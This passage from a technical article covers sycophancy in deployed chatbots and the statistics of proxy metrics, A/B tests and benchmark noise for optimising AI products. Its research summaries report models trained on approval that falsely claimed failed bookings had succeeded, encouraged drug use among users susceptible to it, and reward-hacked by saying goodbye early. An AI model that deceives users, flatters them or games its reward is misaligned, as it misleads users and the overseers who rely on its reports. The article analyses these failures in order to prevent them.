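OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later, it published a fuller account that added changes to the release process. Behavioural problems can now block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, and hands-on testing counts for more. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to the review and to offer an optional early trial to users who want to give detailed feedback.

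The rollback did not remove sycophancy. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, became the default only in August.

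Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and shared a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. So the commercial pressure towards a more agreeable model remained after the company had understood the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026, and that some of them objected to losing it.

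According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions of GPT-4o learned heavily from users' choices between pairs of responses. These versions were popular, but they showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much users reward agreement in itself. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The *objective* version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic versions were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions. The first test measured how well each version answered factual questions when a user kept pushing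 for a different answer. The objective version scored 81.9%, the one without instructions 59.6%, and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

Nearly 400 people then each used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions, but an optimiser scored on satisfaction would have rejected the objective version, which was the most accurate.

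However, the ratings gave no clear reason to add flattery. Users rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the version without instructions, which already agreed with them a lot. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed a moderate difference. The accuracy scores come from a separate benchmark, and participants may rarely have seen the model give in on a question of fact.

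When people can compare assistants directly, many choose the flattering one. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice.

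Real conversations suggest that some misled users never complain because they don't realise they were misled. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which Claude users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that the assistant had validated. Most went on believing them and expressed no regret. In another group of about 50, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, and many regretted it at once, so they knew something had gone wrong. Both outcomes were very rare overall, and the method could only detect regret expressed in the same conversation.

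### Learning to mislead simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown that training on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users played by another language model. After each round of training, the updated model produced new responses for the simulated users to rate.

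In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users usually gave negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. A coding agent trained on user feedback could similarly learn to report success when a test fails, if the user sees only the agent's summary.

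In another setting, users talked about harmful habits such as drug use. The researchers made only some users *gameable*, meaning that they would approve if the model encouraged them to continue. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while treating everyone else appropriately.

Such targeting is hard to detect in averages. If the 2% of users who are gameable approve only of bad behaviour and the rest approve of good behaviour, an assistant that always behaves well gets approval from 98% of users, and one that behaves badly only with gameable users gets 100%. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

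The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when it made up 75% of the data, although it improved the benchmark scores. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

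The researchers chose simulated users who would reward harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate users if their feedback rewards it. It does not measure how often real users would reward manipulation, and the models were much smaller than those now in use.

### A later test on Meta's users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested approval as a training reward with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a response, and about one response in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of the chatbot using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, changing only the weight of the predicted reactions.

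Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained directly on Love reactions, so the correlation could not show what would happen once one was.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in live Love reactions (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
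|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (+0.7% to +18.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (+18.7% to +37.4%) | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight learned to say goodbye too early, in some conversations at every turn. Han and colleagues consider this reward hacking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

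The goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. Per million responses, the most heavily trained version said "bye" about 20,800 more times than the baseline and received 280 more hearts. If a goodbye raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra ones would produce only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest may come from the more cheerful tone that the researchers observed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

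The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent. The trial assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to each version, and one user can send many prompts. The 28% increase would probably still be statistically significant after a correction, but the 9.7% might not.

Users in the trial gave the most hearts to the version with the most visible reward hacking and the lowest helpfulness score, which contradicts a simple version of the argument that real users stop reward hacking. Han and colleagues do not report whether those users later left, or whether the chatbot deceived anyone or treated vulnerable people differently. The trial therefore supports the general worry about using approval as a reward, but not the specific finding that models learn to target susceptible users.

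### How these failures differ from gaming tests

Cursor also trains Composer using automatic tests. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it. The reward is based on the program's tests. Cursor reports that this kind of training also caused unexpected reward hacking. A team that changes the source of the reward therefore has to look for different failures.

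| | Reward from tests | Reward from live user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What training can exploit | Requirements that the tests do not check | Faults that users cannot see, their liking for agreement, and gaps in the recorded data |
| Typical result | Code written to fit the tests | Flattery, false reports of success, or avoidance of difficult work |
| When it becomes visible | Before release, if someone inspects the code or runs new tests | Within hours or days if users object, but possibly months later if they are pleased |
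| Who can see it first | Engineers and reviewers | Users, or staff who read conversations and watch other measures |
| Who is affected before anyone notices | Mostly the developer, if the work has not been released | The users whose reactions provide the training data |

Tests are easier to repair than user feedback because a team can run them again. Once engineers find a loophole, they can add a test for it and check every stored attempt. They cannot ask the original users to react to a different answer, although they can recalculate rewards from the old reactions if they kept the data.

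Using both user feedback and tests can catch some failures that either alone would miss. If an agent falsely claims to have fixed a bug, the user may be pleased, but a test can fail. If it writes code that only handles the examples in the tests, a user with different data may complain. Both can still miss a rare fault, such as a date parser that crashes on leap days.

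## What slow and rare outcome signals cost in sample size and time

A team with enough users can overcome the noise in an outcome signal by collecting more observations, but it must still wait three months for an outcome that takes three months to appear.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

Suppose a team assigns sessions at random to two versions of a product, n to each, and compares the average scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

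SE = σ × √(2/n)

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the necessary n from two conventions. The team accepts a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. The team also wants *80% power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. Measured differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84 × SE. Setting that point equal to the threshold gives

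δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so δ = 2.8 × SE

Substituting for SE and solving for n gives

n = 15.68 × σ²/δ²

For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p, σ² is p(1 − p). Users of the invented coding assistant complete their task in 60% of sessions, so σ² is 0.24. Detecting a rise to 61% takes 15.68 × 0.24/0.01², or about 37,600 sessions per version. Detecting a rise half as large, to 60.5%, takes about four times as many.

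| Rise from 60% | Sessions per version |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 9,400 |
| 1 point | 37,600 |
| 0.1 points | 3.8 million |

These figures assume that sessions are independent. Usually a team assigns users rather than sessions to test groups, and one user's sessions tend to succeed or fail together. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives a toy example in which allowing for this correlation raises the required sample from 1,440 sessions to 3,986. In a real case at Apple, the same correction lengthened the recommended test from one week to four.

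If 2% of sessions receive a rating, collecting 37,600 ratings takes about 1.9 million sessions per version. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias from who responds. With the response rates assumed earlier (2.5% after a success and 1.25% after a failure), a rise in true success from 60% to 61% raises the success rate among rated sessions only from 75% to 75.8%, which takes about 2.4 million sessions per version to detect. If a new version instead made satisfied users more willing to rate, so that 2.7% of successes received a rating, the success rate among rated sessions would rise from 75% to 76.4% without users completing any more tasks.

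### Small tests and false wins

If a team cannot collect 37,600 sessions, a much smaller test will probably miss a one-point gain or misstate its size. With 1,000 sessions per version, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a difference must exceed 4.3 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is one point, the test has about a 7% chance of a significant result. Any significant gain will appear more than four times its true size, and about one in ten significant results will show a loss instead of a gain.

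Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised sales or sign-ups by 337%. The test had 82 visitors on the old page and 75 on the new one, but detecting a 10% relative improvement would have taken about 41,600 per page. They calculate a 63% chance that the result was false, even if one in three ideas tested is a real improvement.

That share matters to an automated optimiser, which may try many changes that do nothing. As with a test suite that accepts some wrong patches, the rarer real improvements are, the larger the share of wins that are false. At the 5% significance level, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement and an equal chance of looking like significant harm. With 80% power, 22% of wins are false if 10% of changes help, and 76% are false if 1% help.

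To bring the false share down from 76% to 5%, the team would have to accept only results that would occur less than about 0.09% of the time if the versions were equally good. With the same power, this stricter threshold requires about 84,000 sessions per version instead of 37,600, only about 2.2 times as many.

### Noise in benchmarks

Proxies that are easy to measure are noisy too. If a coding agent solves 60% of 500 test tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 points. If two versions are tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a one-point gain on one run is weak evidence of improvement.

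Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because neither can get an easier set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

and the last term reduces it whenever the two versions find the same tasks hard. Suppose the versions get the same result on 450 of the 500 tasks, and of the other 50 the new version solves 30 and the old one 20. The gain is two points and its standard error is √50/500, or 1.4 points. Pairing has more than halved the noise, although a two-point gain would still not be significant.

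The remaining noise comes from the choice of tasks in the benchmark and from variation in the agent's behaviour between runs. Repeating each task reduces only the variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that in paired comparisons this variation is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large. Averaging 36 results per task would have reduced the total standard error by about three quarters.

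In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the noise between runs by testing twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on those 500 tasks. Depending on the set-up, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so if each version is run once, a change with no effect has about a 32% chance of appearing to gain at least one point. An optimiser that keeps every apparent gain would keep many such changes.

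With that much variation, detecting a real one-point gain takes 36 runs of the 500 tasks per version, or 18,000 attempts. This is about half the 37,600 sessions needed for the live comparison, because keeping the tasks fixed removes the noise from task selection, but it also means the conclusion applies only to those tasks.

Setting the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token, did not make the runs identical. Two runs matched for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording, and only one of them solved the task.

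Much of this noise can come from only some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a test in which one agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A team could run the stable tasks once, to catch new failures, and repeat only the unstable ones.

Repeating a test does not remove bias caused by differences in equipment. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored 6 points higher on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strictly enforced limits, and 1.54 points higher on SWE-bench with five times the memory. If an optimiser tests its candidate on a less busy machine than the baseline, repeating the comparison on those machines will reproduce the false gain. Alternating the two versions on the same machines avoids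 this.

Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard error, so a team that relied on such figures would plan for between a third and a sixth of the observations it needs.

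### How delay limits the number of decisions

Even a perfectly precise signal is of little use to an optimiser if it arrives too late to affect the next choice. The table shows how many decisions an optimiser can make if it waits for each result before trying the next change.

| Time until the result | Example | Decisions in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A short training run | 8,640 |
| 5 hours | Cursor's update cycle for Composer | 144 |
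| 2 weeks | A live test | About 2 |
| 3 months | A study of long-term behaviour | A third of one |

Live tests at large technology companies usually last one to two weeks, according to *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025). A team that runs twenty two-week tests in parallel can make about 43 decisions a month, but new ideas can build on earlier results only about twice a month. If the twenty candidates share a baseline and each of the 21 versions needs 37,600 sessions, the tests use about 56,000 sessions a day.

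With less traffic, collecting enough data to overcome noise can take longer than waiting for a delayed outcome. Suppose the coding assistant has 10,000 sessions a day. Collecting 37,600 sessions for each of two versions takes seven and a half days. If the team then waits two weeks to see whether the fixes last, the decision takes about three weeks. Collecting enough ratings takes more than a year, even though each rating arrives within minutes.

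### What delay does to a system that learns

Delay also means that a reward can arrive after the model's weights have changed, so that it describes an older model. Cursor therefore collects new reactions from Composer's users after every update. Jackson and colleagues say that even this fresh data is noisy enough to require large batches. They expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

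A trainer can reweight an old attempt by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it. These weights become extreme for long tasks. If the current model is 5% more likely to make each of 100 choices, the attempt counts 131 times as much as before. A few attempts dominate the estimate and make it noisier.

Late rewards can also be credited to the wrong change. If a product changes every few hours and a user cancels after 90 days, the cancellation does not show which of the hundreds of versions caused the dissatisfaction. Attributing the outcome to the latest version would reward or punish unrelated changes. Keeping randomly chosen users on one version for the whole period solves this, but those users miss every improvement made during it.

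The user population also changes over time. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and half of the dissatisfied ones leave, 60 of the remaining 80 are satisfied. The satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 75% even though nothing has improved. Comparing randomly assigned groups removes the effect of changes that affect both groups equally, such as a holiday. But if one version drives away more users, the team has to count everyone it originally assigned, including those who left.

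### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse* reward arrives rarely, often only at the end of a task, such as when a bug fix passes every test, while a *dense* reward arrives at many points during the task. Sparse rewards can measure the outcome more directly, but a model learns from them slowly.

Suppose an agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, each between two options. If it guesses and gets a reward only when all ten are right, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If it learns after each choice whether it was right, it needs about two tries per choice, or 20 in all.

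Training methods that compare attempts within a group provide no learning signal when all the attempts get the same reward. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts in a group of eight fail. At a success rate of 60%, only about 2% of such groups have the same reward for every attempt.

Even when an attempt succeeds, the final reward doesn't show which steps helped. If a score is the sum of contributions from 50 steps, each with the same amount of independent random variation, the variance of the score is 50 times that of a single step's contribution. Estimating one step's effect from the final score therefore takes 50 times as many attempts as measuring that step's contribution directly, for the same precision. Wang notes that both evaluation and training often return a single bit, pass or fail, after a lot of work, and suggests that smaller and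 harder benchmarks will need to extract more information from each task.

### Intermediate rewards that keep the best policy

Adding rewards for intermediate steps, called *reward shaping*, can speed up learning but can also change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts the example of an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It got a reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A coding agent that gets a point for every test it repairs, and no penalty for breaking one, could likewise collect points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test.

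Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising each situation s is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which the agent scales down a reward for each step it has to wait. With γ = 1, moving to a better situation earns exactly as much as moving back costs, so going in circles earns nothing.

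The bonuses cannot change which policy is best if the potential is zero at the end of the task. In the sum of discounted bonuses along a route, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting situation. Every route from the same start therefore gets the same total bonus.

For example, let Φ be the share of ten tests that pass, and γ be 1. An agent starts with four passing tests and gradually raises this to nine, earning bonuses that total 0.5. When the task ends, the potential drops from 0.9 to 0, a deduction of 0.9. The net result is −0.4, the same as for an agent that made no progress. Without that final deduction, the agent would earn more for finishing with more passing tests, and the tests would become part of the goal again.

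Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds or what it rewards, because any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the work to all reward changes that keep the same optimal policies, including multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

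The guarantee has limits that matter for coding agents. It applies to the best possible policy, and a training run that stops early may produce a different one. The bonus also preserves the flaws of the original reward, so an agent that could earn reward by fooling the final tests still can. It speeds up only methods that give credit to individual steps. A method that scores whole attempts at the same task and subtracts the group average cancels the bonus, because every attempt receives the same total amount.

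A good potential is also hard to find. The ideal potential for each situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible, because each bonus then shows immediately whether a step helped. But calculating that would require having already solved most of the problem. A misleading potential can slow learning, even though the best policy stays the same.

### Short tests and long-term effects

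A short test can be precise and still give the wrong answer about the long run. In an invented example, a website adds more advertisements and its revenue immediately rises by 5%. Users gradually learn to ignore the advertisements, and their clicks eventually fall by 8%. If the fall follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 30 days, 37% of it will have happened after two weeks. A test that ends then will find revenue about 2% higher than before, although it will eventually be about 3% lower.

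Google studied this effect on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that simply running an A/B test for longer did not work, because the immediate effect of a change drifted with the season and with other updates to the system. This drift could be larger than the change in users' habits they wanted to measure.

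They added a period after the test in which both groups saw the same version, so any remaining difference had to come from what the users had experienced before. To track the change as it happened, they also gave the new version to a different random set of browsers each day. These browsers normally saw the old version, so comparing them with browsers that had seen the new version for weeks isolated the effect of long exposure.

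The studies usually lasted about three months and showed that users' willingness to click on ads changed with the quality of the ads they had already seen, following roughly exponential curves. The related paper *Focus on the Long-Term* measures quality by the relevance of the ad and its landing page. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

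The study is strong evidence that a short test can favour the wrong choice, because its design separates learned behaviour from the immediate effect. It does not measure whether searchers found what they wanted, and effects may be faster or slower in other products. For example, users might take much longer than three months to leave a coding assistant that produces unmaintainable code.

### Acting before the final result arrives

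The simplest way to learn from a delayed signal is to wait a fixed time after each session before recording its outcome. If a team immediately counts every session without a complaint as a success, the newest version will tend to look best because its users have had the least time to complain.

A team can correct for this if it knows how quickly complaints usually arrive. If 40% of them come on the first day, a version with 200 complaints after one day will probably get about 500 in total. This early estimate is noisier than a full count, and it is wrong if a change to the product affects when people complain. An optimiser could make faults harder to notice, which would delay complaints from the first day to the second week and make it look as if there were fewer of them.

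Another approach is to predict the long-term effect from early measurements. Hohnhold and colleagues built a model to do this for Google's advertisements, and used its predictions to set objectives for the advertising system. Each data point required a long study, so they had very few. They warn that ordinary checks can overstate a model's accuracy when several studies tested similar changes. Their model predicted the effects of changing the number and ranking of advertisements quite well, but the effects of changing the page's design were much harder to predict.

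Teams can also use a slow signal to judge many decisions together. Collis's *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* describes how Facebook keeps a *holdout group* of users who see none of its experimental changes. Comparing them with other users reveals the changes' cumulative effect. If 20 changes each raise task success by 0.1 points, detecting any one of them takes 3.8 million sessions per version, but detecting their combined effect of two points takes 9,400. The comparison cannot show which changes helped, but it can show whether the changes chosen with the faster proxy improved the outcome overall.

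### The cost of one decision

This table compares the signals for the coding assistant, assuming independent observations and 10,000 sessions a day, split equally between two versions. Except where noted, each signal starts at 60% and the team wants to detect a one-point rise with 80% power.

| Signal | Observations per version | Time for one decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build success, starting at 95% | 7,400 builds | Hours, on stored requests | Computing |
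| Test pass rate on 500 fixed tasks | 18,000 attempts | Hours to days, depending on the number of machines | Computing |
| Latency, for a 5% change | 6,300 sessions, if the standard deviation equals the mean | A day or two | Keeping equipment and traffic comparable |
| Kept edits | 37,600 sessions | About 8 days | Exposing users to a version that may be worse |
| Ratings | 37,600 ratings from 1.9 million sessions | More than a year | Traffic, with the response bias still present |
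| Expert acceptance | 37,600 reviews | About 20 working years for one person, at half an hour per review | Skilled people's time |
| Task success, checked after two weeks | 37,600 sessions | About 3 weeks | Finding out what happened in each session |
| Three-month retention | 37,600 users | Three months, plus the time to enrol 75,000 users | Time, and keeping each user on one version |

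## Choosing and weighting proxies from past experiments

A team that has run many randomised tests can use the results to choose a fast metric. For each past test, it records the effect on every candidate metric and the later effect on the north star metric. It then looks for candidates for which the two effects rose and fell together across tests. A team with 200 old tests of its coding assistant might find, for example, that changes which raised the share of kept edits in the first week usually also raised three-month retention.

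The method compares changes rather than users. Users who keep more edits may stay longer because they program more, and a change that raises kept edits doesn't give anyone more programming to do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who broadly expected this kind of bias in proxies learned from user records alone. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, methods that relied on such records often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

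### Sensitivity and directional agreement

Zito and colleagues judged metrics for a large recommender system at Google by two properties. *Sensitivity* is how readily a metric shows a statistically significant change, which they measured as the share of past tests in which it did. *Directional agreement* is how closely a metric's movements match those of the north star metric. They measured this as the correlation, across tests, between a test's short-term effect on the metric and its long-term effect on daily active users, which they averaged over the last 7 days of a 30-day test.

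Across 70 metrics and more than 300 tests, the metrics that moved most easily tended to agree least with the north star. The short-term count of daily active users had the highest agreement and the lowest sensitivity.

A weighted sum of several metrics can do better than any one of them. A set of weights is *Pareto optimal* if no other set improves sensitivity or agreement without making the other worse. Zito and colleagues looked for such sets by dividing sensitivity into 14 bands and finding the weights with the highest correlation in each. This gives a short list of proxies, from which the team still has to choose one.

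They then tried their chosen proxy on more than 500 tests from the following six months. It showed a significant change 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. In tests where the long-term north star clearly moved, the proxy detected 72% of those changes, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star, and it never moved in the opposite direction. In other analyses, it moved in the opposite direction in fewer than 1% of tests.

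The 8.5 figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which Google did not publish. It could mean a rise from 2% of tests to 17%, or from 10% to 85%. High sensitivity alone is also not evidence that a proxy is useful, since changing the size of a button may affect clicks in every test. Better evidence comes from tests where the long-term north star showed no clear change. In those tests, the average effect on the north star was still positive when the effect on the proxy was positive.

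Zito and colleagues recommend improving the test before building a proxy, for example by counting only the users a change could affect. They also refit their weights every five or six months, in case the relationships have changed.

### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties in one number. The quality of a proxy is the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the north star:

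quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. The signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across past tests, and the noise is the variance of its measurement error in the planned test. Doubling the number of users halves the noise, so the same proxy has higher quality in a larger test.

Suppose first-week retention has r = 0.9, but its noise is nine times its signal in a test with 100,000 users per version. Accepted suggestions have r = 0.5, and their noise in the same test is a quarter of their signal. Retention then has a quality of 0.9/√10, or 0.28, compared with 0.45 for accepted suggestions. With 10 million users per version, retention has a quality of 0.86 and accepted suggestions have 0.50. Retention becomes the better proxy above about 370,000 users per version.

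Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the idea on 307 A/B tests with roughly 1 million to 100 million users each. They combined three metrics, using weights that depended on each test's size, and measured quality on tests not used for fitting. The combination scored 0.302, compared with 0.279 for a method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single metric. They give no error bars, so the advantage over fixed weights may be partly due to chance.

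All three qualities are low. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the measured proxy effect has the same sign as the true north star effect with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. This is about 60% for a quality of 0.302 and 59% for 0.279. Many of these tests involve tiny effects, so a wrong sign does little harm. But even a carefully chosen proxy is only slightly better than chance for a typical single decision, and its benefit comes from using it for many decisions.

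### Blending the proxy with the north star metric

Often a team can measure the north star during the test, but too imprecisely to decide on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a paper from Netflix, proposes deciding on a weighted average of the two measured effects:

blend = a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on north star)

The team ships the change if the blend is significantly above zero. The best weight a is the one that produces the largest expected gain in the north star, and for large enough tests a close approximation is

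weights ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ × Γ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the two metrics across past tests, and Γ is its north star column. Ω is the covariance matrix of the metrics among individual users, n is the number of users per version, and z is the significance threshold in standard errors. The last step is to scale the two weights to add up to 1. As n grows, the noise term 2Ω/n approaches zero and the north star's weight approaches 1.

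In Chou's simulation, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the north star, with a correlation of 0.8. Σ therefore has variances of 1 and 0.01 and a covariance of 0.08. Among users, the variances are 25 and 16 and the covariance is 8. The threshold z is 1.645, which a useless change exceeds 5% of the time.

With 2,000 users per version, 2/n is 0.001 and 1 + z² is 3.706. The matrix in brackets then has 1.0927 and 0.0693 on its diagonal and 0.1096 off it. Inverting it and multiplying by Γ gives weights proportional to

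- proxy: 0.0693 × 0.08 − 0.1096 × 0.01 = 0.0044
- north star: 1.0927 × 0.01 − 0.1096 × 0.08 = 0.0022

The proxy's weight is therefore 0.0044/0.0066, or 0.67. The same steps with 20,000 users give 0.11.

These weights depend on the units, so a weight of 0.11 does not mean that the proxy hardly matters. A typical north star effect in this simulation is a tenth the size of a typical proxy effect, so the north star needs a large weight to have much influence. If the team expressed both effects in standard deviations of the true effects, the same rule would give the proxy a weight of 0.95 at 2,000 users and 0.56 at 20,000.

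The proxy earns its weight by needing fewer users. Suppose a change raises the north star by one standard deviation, 0.1. By the usual sample-size arithmetic, detecting this on the north star with 80% power takes (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 16/0.1², or about 19,800 users per version. Such a change raises the proxy by 0.8 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.6 from one change to another. The proxy shows a significant rise 80% of the time when

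0.8 = 1.645 × √(50/n) + 0.84 × √(0.36 + 50/n)

which gives n of about 1,770, less than a tenth as many.

Chou's formulas also show what each rule gains and how often it goes wrong. In this table, 100% is the gain from shipping exactly the changes that truly raise the north star. A "useless" change has no true effect on the north star.

| Decision rule | Gain, 2,000 users | Useless changes shipped, 2,000 users | Gain, 20,000 users | Useless changes shipped, 20,000 users |
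|---|---|---|---|---|
| North star only | 27% | 5% | 77% | 5% |
| Proxy only | 76% | 34% | 80% | 45% |
| Blend | 77% | 31% | 87% | 21% |

In the small test, the blend is hardly better than the proxy alone. In the large test, it gains more than either metric alone and results in half as many useless launches as the proxy. With the proxy alone, larger tests lead to more useless launches, because changes that do nothing for the north star can still have real effects on the proxy, and a larger test detects more of those effects.

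The blend can also lead to different decisions from the same measured effects, depending on the sample size. If the proxy rises by 1 and the north star falls by 0.1, the rule is to ship the change at 2,000 users, where the fall is well within the noise, but to reject it at 20,000, where the fall is 2.5 standard errors.

An optimiser needs a strict threshold to keep out false wins, and this also shifts weight to the proxy. With 20,000 users, raising the z threshold from 1.645 to 3 raises the proxy's weight from 0.11 to 0.27. Chou also finds that many small tests produce a larger total gain than a few large ones, but proves this only for thresholds up to about 2.4.

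Netflix applied the rule to a programme of 15 tests with 50 new versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star metric. About 60% of versions had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. At the median size of 5 million users per version, the rule gave clicks a weight of 52%. The weight was 100% below about 2 million users and about 10% at 25 million. Chou estimated that the blend had a higher expected gain than either metric alone across the whole range of sizes, but this estimate depends on the next tests resembling those 15.

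### Shared sampling error

The two measurements in a test usually come from the same people. If chance puts more heavy users in the group with the new version, both clicks and retention will look better there, whatever the change does. Across many tests, these accidents make the metrics appear to move together:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

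With Chou's simulated values, the measured effects of changes that do nothing would still have a correlation of 8/√(25 × 16), or 0.4.

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) estimates the last term from data on individual users and subtracts it. Without this correction, the sampling errors could hide a harmful proxy. For example, people who click a lot also tend to buy a lot, so the errors in clicks and purchases have a positive covariance, even though a change that adds misleading headlines may raise clicks and lower purchases.

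The problem appears in Netflix's data, where the apparent slope between a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 comparisons was about 50% steeper with 1 million users per test than with 15 million. Subtraction reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. However, the researchers measured that error against their own corrected estimate from the full-sized tests, so the 63% is not an independent check of the method.

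Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, a paper from the online retailer Zalando, argues that subtraction can make the choice of proxy worse even if it is exactly right on average. The paper gives an example with two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects with the north star | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
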